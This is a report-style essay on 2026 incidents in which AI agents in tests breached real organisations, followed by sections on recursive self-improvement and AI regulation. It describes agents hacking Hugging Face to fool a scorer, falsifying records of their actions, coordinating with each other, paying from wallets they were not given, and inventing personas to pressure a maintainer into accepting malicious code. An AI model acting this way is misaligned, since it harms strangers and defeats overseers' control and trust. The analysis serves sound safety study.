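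The trouble usually began with agents whose task was impossible. By one estimate, 30% to 40% of the target programs could not be broken through the flaw named in the instructions. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the flags without attacking the programs. But a paper they had read about the test led them to expect that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to fool it. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the flags they already had.

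### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted information about the scorer. They had an AI model classify the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and most of these agents gave several reasons. Early reports had said that the agents wanted the answers to their test. In July, for example, Fortune (2026) described them as searching Hugging Face's datasets for solutions.

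| Reason found in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the primary reason for about 60 of the 100, and solutions or records were the primary reason for about 30. These figures are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, did the classifying, and the researchers did not have time to check its work in detail. They also could not rule out that it misled them.

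There is better evidence that many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. One noted that the user had authorised only the target server. Another reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back. One refused to join, and another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset because it would be social engineering (tricking a person into giving access). But ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. At most six considered alerting a person, and none did.

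Agents also falsified parts of the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found this in at least 96 of about 1,300 records, though every case they spotted was a small and obvious trial. When the agents reasoned about doing this, they focused on the automated scorer. They seldom wrote about hiding anything from people, although they often discussed getting past automated security checks at both companies.

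Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn how the scorer worked. An agent that coordinated much of the cheating had others recruit agents with little of their working budget left, and these recruits ended their runs early. An agent interested only in its own score would have no reason to do this unless it had already given up on its task, as some had. OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain settings, which might explain this behavior, but the terms of the investigation did not allow the investigators to study the training.

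### Break-ins during tests by Anthropic and AISI

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found that Claude had breached three companies, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026). SC Media's *Anthropic Claude models compromised 3 companies during testing* reports that the breaches involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation. The models had been doing exercises that involve finding a hidden item on a practice network. A misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that hosted the exercises, had left the network connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

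Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes three cases. Claude Opus 4.7 downloaded a real business's user data and deleted records. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that real systems installed. An internal research model broke into unrelated accounts before stopping. By September, Anthropic had disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 read a user's personal information on an outside system after trying and failing to abort.

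Anthropic's models had more reason than OpenAI's agents to think their actions were allowed. Mythos 5 mistook its environment for a simulation, and the real business that Opus 4.7 attacked had the same name as its fictional target. But mistaken identity can't fully explain what Opus did, because it behaved much the same in Anthropic's re-runs when it had stronger evidence of the mistake.

The failure at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was different because AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models in July. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two in a single run.

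In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the submission, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code. An agent also left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, and later agents found and used what it left behind.

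AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems on the morning of 28 July and stopped all the runs within about an hour. It found no resulting harm. AISI attributes the behaviour to the agents persistently pursuing the exercise, and admits that some of the prompts wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. But agents also broke the limits set for them in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve it properly. AISI cannot yet say when or to what extent the agents treated their surroundings as real.

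### Cases that emerged later

OpenAI opened a public list of incidents after the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the list had 19 entries by mid-October. Most of the incidents dated from May or June, and OpenAI had found or disclosed them only months later. On 18 November, the company disclosed the email case shown in the table.

| What the agent was doing | What it did | Evidence about the reason | Source |
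|---|---|---|---|
| Research for a test task | Downloaded 24 years of hospital-bed data from a government website that had blocked it | It questioned whether this was ethical and went on; an automated grader marked some of the answers correct | Forlini |
| A test task that required a payment | Paid from a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it | It wrote that the money was "effectively abandoned" | Forlini |
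| Grading another model's work | Tried to submit fraudulent reports of what it had found | Unclear | Forlini |
| Continuing after a reset of its working context | Wrote scripts to copy outgoing email secretly to an outsider, but never ran them | OpenAI suspects a side effect of training against hidden instructions, but is uncertain | Hindustan Times |

In September, a group of outside researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had made about 17,000 posts on a dormant German wiki for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). OpenAI acknowledged that it had not previously disclosed the episode.

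Australia's government began a forensic investigation after an OpenAI agent opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal government server, according to YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026). An open investigation is little evidence of why the agent did this, and this news account is weaker evidence than a technical report.

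In October, the research company Trajectory Labs deliberately provoked agents built on Google's technology by asking them for the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist and repeatedly telling them never to give up. The problems supposedly belonged to a benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that on 20 October about 40 agents began probing Epoch's live website for administrators' login details and private test records. Some posed as staff. Epoch noticed and opened a channel for the agents to write to its employees, and received 487 messages in three hours. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents recognised that it was a copy and went back to the real one.

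Nobody had told these agents to break in. But they had orders never to stop, and their task had no solution, so their behavior is better evidence of how agents act under pressure than of what they do unprompted. Trajectory Labs says the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch could not confirm this.

*AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026) lists Meta among the companies whose agents left a test environment and reached an outside organisation in the summer. Other reports about Meta concern Muse, an assistant that people use on their own devices. One Meta employee discovered that Muse had read private messages in the app Signal, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *These AI Agents Are Clawing For Your Data*, and Reuters counted more than 24 internal posts about things Muse had done unprompted. Meta called these isolated incidents and blamed several of them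 on hallucination, in which a model makes something up.

The same article describes a test of xAI's Grok Bot by NewCore, which sells security for AI agents. Two bots tried 31 times in five days to get into employees' other applications, without success. One bot's owner had told it four times not to act on its own. NewCore has a commercial interest in such findings, but its test and the Muse reports are among the few pieces of evidence from released products.

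### Scoring errors in narrow systems

Programs have exploited badly designed scores for a long time. In 2016 OpenAI trained one to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The designers wanted the boat to go fast, but they rewarded the program for points, which the game awards for hitting targets along the course. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles there, crashing and catching fire, without finishing the race. It scored about 20% more than human players on average.

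The Hugging Face breach started from a similar gap, because OpenAI wanted to measure a skill but gave its agents a score to obtain. The program in the boat game could only steer, so it could exploit the score only within the game. An agent with internet access can also act on the machine that runs the test, on the scorer, and on anybody else's computer that might hold useful information, so its ways of obtaining the score include crimes against strangers.

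The boat program also had no information about what its designers wanted, so it could not have identified circling as cheating or hidden it. The agents in July had the rule in their instructions, repeated it in their reasoning and tried to disguise that they had broken it. Under Shah and colleagues' definitions, the agents' behaviour is misalignment because they broke the rule knowingly, while the boat's is closer to a mistake.

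Repair is harder too. OpenAI's designers could change the scoring and restart the race. Centrum.cz's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů* (2026) reports that, according to the California authorities, Hugging Face's security team spent two weeks dealing with the attack's consequences.

### Competing explanations

Poor set-ups do not fully explain the behaviour. Badly configured tests gave Anthropic's models the opportunity, and AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone. Clear instructions prevented the behaviour in re-runs of the Opus 4.7 case, but not at OpenAI, where the agents put enormous effort into getting around instructions that clearly permitted only one route.

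In *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier calls this "genie behavior", after the spirit that grants wishes literally. The comparison fits agents that follow the wording of their orders but ignore the purpose. It fits the July agents less well, because they violated the wording too. Yoshua Bengio, quoted by Forlini, offers a more specific explanation. If a scoring program fails to detect cheating during training, it rewards the cheating, and the model becomes more likely to cheat again. The hospital-data case is consistent with this, because the grader accepted some of the improperly obtained answers. On Bengio's account, agents cheat more because of what their training rewarded than because they are pursuing a high score on a particular test.

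People who expect new kinds of risk from AGI see this behavior as an early sign of worse to come. Writing about alignment problems that OpenAI had disclosed, Zvi said that models that circumvent restrictions to finish a task show early forms of instrumental convergence. The 66% of agents that sought infrastructure or login details fit that description, since these resources would help with almost any goal.

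The cases also resolve Thorstad's doubt about the Lego brick example, because the agents of 2026 could restate their instructions accurately and still act against them. His larger objection stands, because being willing to hack a company for a test result falls far short of being willing to disempower humanity. One agent chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines because it judged that this posed "huge ethical risks", though it kept using the access it had stolen.

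Kapoor and Narayanan would ask whether controls outside the model worked. At AISI they mostly did. A maintainer rejected the code, and monitoring caught the rest within days, though AISI adds that the margin was sometimes narrow and depended on human vigilance. At OpenAI, several layers of control failed together. The cryptocurrency case shows another gap, because a spending limit on a company's own accounts does not stop an agent from paying with someone else's money.

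All the break-ins relied on hacking skill, which fits the view that one dangerous ability is enough to cause harm. But inventing a group of people to win over a sceptical maintainer takes broader abilities than finding flaws in software. Schneier objects to the word "rogue". He told the Daily Caller News Foundation that when a dog bites someone, the owner is responsible. Critics such as Bender and Hanna make a similar complaint, that talk of powerful AI diverts attention from the companies that deploy it.

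Poor set-ups gave the agents access. Most of what they did with it came from a habit of putting the score above the rules, which they probably learned in training. In that limited sense, they pursued aims that nobody had approved. The agents that sacrificed their own runs for the group are the best evidence that any had an aim beyond the score, though training to collaborate could have produced it. The email scripts and the fraudulent grading reports remain unexplained.

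### The missing rate

None of this shows how often agents exceed their instructions in ordinary use. AISI's figures amount to 10 runs in 122, or about 8%, while Anthropic's first review found six in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's, probably in large part because the conditions differed. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access in a single difficult exercise, while Anthropic counted every run in which Claude could have got online, whether or not it had any reason to.

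AISI's comparison between models is also less informative than it looks. Agents went out of bounds in nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, one of the 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol, and none of the 44 with the other five models. By the 3/p rule, 44 runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above about 7%. The rule also assumes that runs are independent, and these were not, because some agents used what earlier ones had left for them.

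Testers had removed protections in the main cases. OpenAI says its models were "operating under reduced safeguards", and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking. Both were measuring the most a model could do, which is a sensible purpose for a test but doesn't show how models typically behave in everyday work. The testers also told the agents to attack something. An agent that has spent hours trying to break into one computer may attack another more readily than an agent preparing a tax return would.

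Most of the evidence comes from the companies concerned. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report by Wijk and colleagues, who say the company redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. Their inquiry did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. OpenAI has conceded that neither it nor the field has a clear standard for reporting misalignment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. California, which sued the company in November, alleges that OpenAI acknowledged at least 80 cases internally, about four times the number on its public list in October.

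Wider counts are also hard to interpret. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of which involved both overreach and deception to some degree. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) gives more than 300 reports for July, nearly double the figure for June. But the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that also tracks such reports, counted 11.3 a day in the month to 7 August and 10.5 a day at an earlier peak in March, so the summer rise was less unusual than the comparison with June suggests. None of these counts is adjusted for the number of agents in use. A rise could mean worse behaviour, more agents, or more people looking for incidents after July.

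### Survival and takeover

The known evidence does not show an agent trying to preserve itself for its own sake in any of these cases. Some of the July agents ended their runs for the benefit of others. One hesitated, writing that stopping would waste its remaining budget and forfeit its chance of success, which fits the off-switch example. It ended its run once others had persuaded it that its chance was already close to nothing. The cases therefore do not support the kind of survival instinct that LeCun denies, and they only slightly support the claim that agents will protect themselves as a means to other ends.

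These incidents are also poor evidence about takeover. The agents were trying to get a passing mark, and they focused less on Hugging Face after finding little about the scorer in its systems. Many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment on 12 July, probably because something outside the test shut them down. When Hugging Face locked out the rest, some waited or told the others that they had lost access. Dario Amodei has warned that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a lasting network of hijacked computers, but that is a forecast about future models. In November, some people blamed AI for failures at Microsoft, an American bank and the US aviation regulator, but IBTimes UK reports that investigators traced them to ordinary technical faults.

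The evidence is strongest for autonomy. The agents ran for days without anyone approving their steps, which gave them time to find one another, divide up the work and recover from setbacks. Stuart Russell told a conference in November that OpenAI had also lost control of a large part of its own computing infrastructure. People regained control, but slowly. OpenAI detected the suspicious activity on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out.

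## Whether AI that does AI research leaves time to respond

How much a delay like OpenAI's in July matters depends partly on how capable the next models become in the meantime. AI does a growing share of the work of building those models. Some researchers expect this to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI builds the next, and fear that people would have no time to correct mistakes. Others expect that slow experiments, limited computing power and the need to check results will hold the pace down.

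### From a chip-layout tool to an AI researcher

Narrow AI can decide where each component goes on a computer chip, a job that engineers would otherwise do. Better chips help developers train better models, so a chip-layout tool speeds up AI research, but only at one step. If layout took 5% of the total time and became instant, the whole process would still take 95% as long. People would still need to make the chips, train a model on them and decide what to try next.

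虎嗅网's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of the field, distinguishes AI that improves something else from AI that improves itself and then takes part in the next round. To count as self-improvement, the change must also last. Thinking for longer may give a model a better answer, but it doesn't change the model. OpenAI reportedly credits AI with chip designs up to 14% better on a combined measure of power use, performance and area. By this standard, that is self-improvement only if the chips lead to a better chip-designing AI.

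A general-purpose model can write training code, run experiments, interpret the results and suggest the next experiment. These are all steps in building its successor, so a better model can speed up the whole process of building the next one. In 1965, the mathematician I. J. Good described the extreme case, in which "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines" (quoted in Salvaggio, 2026, *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow.

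Researchers have built small versions of the loop. According to 虎嗅网, an agent system called AIDE² worked alone for eight days and found seven improvements to the software around a model. A similar system, ELITE, raised its score on a programming test from 60.0% to 85.6%. Neither changed the underlying model. In another experiment, a mid-sized model edited its own weights and improved for eight consecutive rounds, gaining 6.6 percentage points on unfamiliar mathematics problems, but the same method failed on smaller models or damaged them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026) surveys such work and concludes that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at finding them. Wen does not think anyone has yet shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

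An AI system that does AI research, like the automated researcher OpenAI plans, would not have to be AGI, although it would need far broader abilities than a chip-layout tool. Any loss of time to respond could therefore begin before AGI exists.

### When feedback speeds up and when it fades

A simple model shows what the loop depends on. Software efficiency is the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power, and r is the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips, so that doubling efficiency also doubles the research done each month.

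To double efficiency once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before, but the improved AI does that work twice as fast. The time for each doubling, compared with the last, is

2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

| r | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | First five doublings, if the first takes 12 months |
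|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times as long | 12, 24, 48, 96 and 192 months (31 years in all) |
| 1 | The same | 12 months each (5 years in all) |
| 2 | 0.71 times as long | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months (under 3 years in all) |

Even when AI does all the research, progress continues but slows down if r is below 1, and accelerates if r is above 1. With r = 2, the model predicts infinitely many doublings within about 41 months, which is impossible, so some factor it leaves out must prevent this.

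The model leaves out at least three things. Researchers need computing power to test ideas, and better software doesn't increase the number of data centres. Some experiments take a fixed time, so an AI researcher who thinks ten times faster may still wait two months for a training run to finish. And a fixed r accounts for ideas becoming harder to find, but only at a constant rate. If researchers use up the easy improvements, r could start above 1 and then fall below it.

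*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses richer models with several feedback loops. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the strengths of the links in each loop. Suppose a 1% gain in capability adds 0.5% to research output, and 1% more research output adds 1.2% to capability. The product is 0.6, so an initial 1% gain leads to a further 0.6%, then 0.36%, and the total levels off at 2.5%. If the product were above 1, each round would add more than the last. From a rough calculation, the researchers find that the loops are not yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration but seem to be getting stronger. They also warn that AI might improve at the benchmarks used in AI research without improving as much at other valuable work.

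The speed of AI progress alone does not show whether the feedback from AI doing AI research outpaces the rise in research difficulty. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the two using a "reproduction number", like the one epidemiologists use for infections. In its model, progress can be rapid while the number is below 1, for instance because companies buy more chips. The number can also pass 1 before progress visibly accelerates, and this need not happen at any particular level of capability.

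### How one slow step limits the whole

People who expect bottlenecks to hold often cite Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. If 80% of AI research became instant, the remaining 20% would take as long as before, so the whole would go at most 1/0.2 = 5 times faster. If that 80% became ten times faster, the whole would go about 3.6 times faster.

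As Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, people could not review it fast enough, and Anthropic called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. At Google, AI writes more than 75% of production code, but 虎嗅网 reports that only 11.9% of code submissions had very little human involvement. It also gives an estimate that checking results accounts for 74.8% to 93.6% of the cost of self-improvement.

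The speedup stays limited to fivefold only as long as people keep doing the remaining 20% of the work. Anthropic could let Claude review code too, and competition gives it a reason to. That would end the delay from human review, but human review is also a safeguard. Even a fivefold limit would not be very reassuring, because ten years of progress at the old rate would take two.

### Measurements at Anthropic

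Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. In September it published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads" under human supervision. That share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Both figures are self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the index's ratings. The figures also measure Claude's share of the work rather than how fast the work goes. A company could automate many tasks without speeding up its research if those tasks weren't causing the delays.

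Anthropic was more cautious about speed at first. In its August 2026 risk report, it accepted that AI had made its research significantly faster, but did not think AI had doubled the speed (Benzinga, 2026). It had become less confident of this judgement because its models had begun to reach the top of the scale on its most concrete tests.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gave a higher estimate. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks working with Anthropic's staff, internal data and test scores from unreleased models. Their central measure, an index combining the models' results on many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress at its earlier rate in one year. METR judged overall that capabilities on well-specified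 tasks were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It estimated, with much uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If AI's contribution simply adds to the others, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old pace. Infobae reports that METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

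Outsiders cannot check the most important part of the case because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing it would give other companies "a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. Salvaggio notes that METR's report appeared shortly before Anthropic's share offering and says the company commissioned it. METR accepts no payment for such work, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though AI companies give it access to their models.

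A companion report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR finds it plausible that these models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research, and says the August report understated the acceleration.

### What the staff say, and what a doubling implies

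Anthropic's employees describe a much larger effect. In informal polls, users of its most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, roughly double what they had reported with Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised a staff survey for its small sample, coarse questions and framing. People also misjudge their own speed. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them about 20% faster.

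Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the Anthropic assessment or see the full version, thinks an effect of this size is plausible. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she works backwards from the doubling in three steps:

1. Capability grows through both training compute and better software. If compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve about two to three times as fast for overall progress to double.
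2. Better software takes both labour and experiments. If the two are equally important and experiments don't increase, research output grows with the square root of labour, so labour has to increase by a factor of about four to nine.
3. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so the necessary increase keeps rising. Cotra's rough estimate for the present is ten.

The square root is the most questionable assumption. It implies that extra labour can make up for a shortage of experiments without limit, so that 100 times the labour gives ten times the output. Under Amdahl's law, by contrast, if half of the work were experiments that nobody could shorten, no amount of labour could more than double the pace. Researchers can avoid some experiments by choosing better ones, but they still have to run a large training job to find out how a large model behaves. The truth is probably somewhere between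 the two, and where it lies largely determines whether the speedup is closer to twofold or tenfold.

### OpenAI's research intern and two rejected papers

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours still needed human intervention. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), considers the trend on OpenAI's real research tasks flat.

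Public data give Naam's view some support. Epoch AI, a research group with an index similar to METR's measure, found that the best public score had risen steadily by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Zvi replies in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration at Anthropic becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic itself had estimated progress at 1.7 times the old rate before METR added the newest of these models. The two observations can both be true, since Epoch follows the best model from any company and METR studied one company's internal work. But the public can't examine the strongest evidence of acceleration, because it depends on unreleased models.

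AI agents did poorly in an independent test of whole research projects. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, a $3,000 budget for model use, web access and computers for experiments. The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' work. They gave it scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both of the agents' papers, according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*.

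The agents read the literature, set up the computers and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They were much worse at choosing which ideas to pursue and dropping ones that failed. Their own reviewing tools flagged many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly didn't fix them, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient tool. Neither spent half of its budget. Two papers are a very small sample, the reviewers had their own ideas about how to answer the questions, and newer models have come out since.

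AI systems with these failings could still speed up research a lot. Anthropic reports that on a test of reproducing published results from a paper's code and data, AI systems' success rate rose from about 20% in 2024 to near the maximum fifteen months later. A laboratory gains a lot from assistants that can reliably run the experiments its researchers choose. METR likewise heard that most of the acceleration at Anthropic came from AI assistance and little from autonomous work. In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) found in October that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor.

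Reports since then mostly cover what companies say about themselves. *2027*, a post by the anonymous blogger therandomarchivist, quotes the Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". The post also says OpenAI has rated GPT-6.2 Astra's self-improvement capabilities as "High", but neither statement measures how much faster research is going.

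### Calls to slow down and reasons to doubt them

Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September 2026, while METR was still working at Anthropic. He wrote that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry, and urged companies to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models". The essay proposes outside evaluators based inside AI companies, industry coordination on the speed of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Jensen Huang and Donald Trump opposed it.

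Critics can point out that Anthropic was speeding up when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. Amodei partly answers this by arguing for coordination, since a company that slows down alone may only lose its lead. But the essay is still weak evidence of what Anthropic will do if other companies don't slow down.

More than 20 researchers also raised concerns about pace in a paper published the same month. They include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic, and Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop modern neural networks. According to Exame's *Pace of AI evolution could become uncontrollable in the coming years, says study*, they write that some tentative extrapolations suggest AI will automate research projects lasting several months by mid-2028. In an earlier pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, METR said only that this might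 happen in under a decade. The range of authors makes it harder to dismiss the warning as one company's marketing, although Pachocki and Clark work for companies that profit from belief in rapid progress. An extrapolation also can't show whether the trend will continue.

Cotra goes further and says that if each gain in capability makes researchers faster and the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation of METR's result gives superintelligence within a year. METR's own findings only partly support this. METR saw no significant bottleneck in computing power, data or new algorithms that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it was not confident and had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times.

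The rejected papers suggest that scientific judgement may be one of the obstacles Kapoor and Narayanan rely on, and the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues suggests that the current feedback would fade. But past forecasts are a reason not to be complacent. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress this year by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

A doubling of the pace could be a one-time increase or the start of a continuing acceleration, and next year's data could help show which. If Anthropic's index keeps rising at about twice the old rate while its staff and computing power grow as before, the gain from AI assistance will look like a one-time increase. If the index rises at four times the old rate without matching growth in staff and computing power, that would be strong evidence of compounding feedback. The Decoder reports that Anthropic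 considers a stall unlikely and places itself on a path where efficiency keeps improving and people still choose the direction.

### Less time to correct every other harm

Systems that do AI research can speed up the development of more powerful AI. A narrow system such as a flawed credit-scoring model can harm many borrowers, but it doesn't speed up the development of a more powerful credit-scoring model. Faster AI development leaves people less time to notice and respond to harms such as cyberattacks and job losses, though it adds no new harm by itself.

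To defend against misuse, software companies need time to repair flaws that a new model can find, and governments need time to set up checks on orders for synthetic DNA. If a defence takes a year to put in place and models improve at twice the old rate, it has to withstand models that would have taken two years to arrive at the old rate.

Misalignment becomes harder to correct because a flawed model can help to train its successors before anyone finds the flaw. Sarma and colleagues add that research agents already have an insider's access to a laboratory's most sensitive code, data and models, so an outsider who compromised an agent could subtly influence later systems. If AI progress speeds up, the jobs that workers retrain for could disappear before they finish retraining. Legislatures are slower still. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard,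 Tolkien's walking tree, because they act so slowly.

AI can also speed up the response. Chen and colleagues' agents reduced known faults in a small model within 48 hours, and similar systems could find and repair software flaws. If safety research also went twice as fast, developers would keep up on the work they can do on a computer. But some studies would still take several months, such as observing how people use a model over that time or running a laboratory trial like the one with novice biologists.

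METR's assessment, which lasted about 11 weeks, shows how tight the schedule has become. At twice the old pace, Anthropic's models would have improved as much in that time as they once did in 22 weeks. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October, so the subject of METR's investigation was changing while the work was still under way.

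## How company policies and laws treat general and narrow AI

Legislators and AI companies have had to write rules without knowing whether AGI will pose different risks from narrow AI. They have decided which systems the rules cover based on what people use a system for, how general and large the model is, or whether it has a particular dangerous ability. Each choice implies a different view of where the danger comes from. None of the main rules depends on whether a system counts as AGI.

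### Rules that depend on use

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies an AI system as high-risk based on its use. The listed uses include assessing loan applicants, deciding who receives welfare benefits and sorting job applications. AI used to keep a regulated product safe, such as a medical device, can also count. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the training data, keep logs and make sure a person can overrule the system.

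A bank's credit-scoring model is high-risk under the EU AI Act even though it can do nothing else. A model like the one that scored Dutch families' applications for childcare benefit very probably is too. A chatbot can do far more than either, but it isn't high-risk when it helps someone plan a holiday. If an employer uses the same chatbot to rank job applicants, the duties for high-risk systems apply. In July 2026 the EU postponed those duties until December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

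Such a rule works best when a system has a defined purpose, which Gebru and Torres say a general system lacks. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. Legislators added them during the negotiations.

### Rules that depend on generality and scale

The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Developers have heavier duties if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. They must test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Developers can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can extend these duties to models below the threshold.

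California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations, and also covers only general models. Its main duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. They must also report critical safety incidents, which the law defines narrowly. Loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, so it could qualify only under a clause about models that deceive their developer to get around the developer's controls. New York and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws, and New York's takes effect in January 2027.

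In May, OpenAI (2026) explained in its *Frontier Governance Framework* how its safety practices meet the Californian and European requirements. The framework uses "systemic risks" to mean the dangers that either law covers. It applies to the models OpenAI has released, but to internal use only where a model might circumvent oversight.

Computing power is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it doesn't measure what the model can do. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, then after two years a developer could match the abilities of a model that once took 10²⁵ operations to train using a quarter as many. The AI Act would not presume that the new model poses systemic risk.

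### Rules that depend on dangerous abilities

Companies base their own rules mostly on whether a model can do something specific and harmful. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks abilities in three areas. To be tracked, an ability must pose a danger that is plausible, measurable and severe, that was impossible with the tools of 2021, and whose harm would be immediate or irreparable. "Severe" means thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

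| Area | High threshold | Critical threshold |
|---|---|---|
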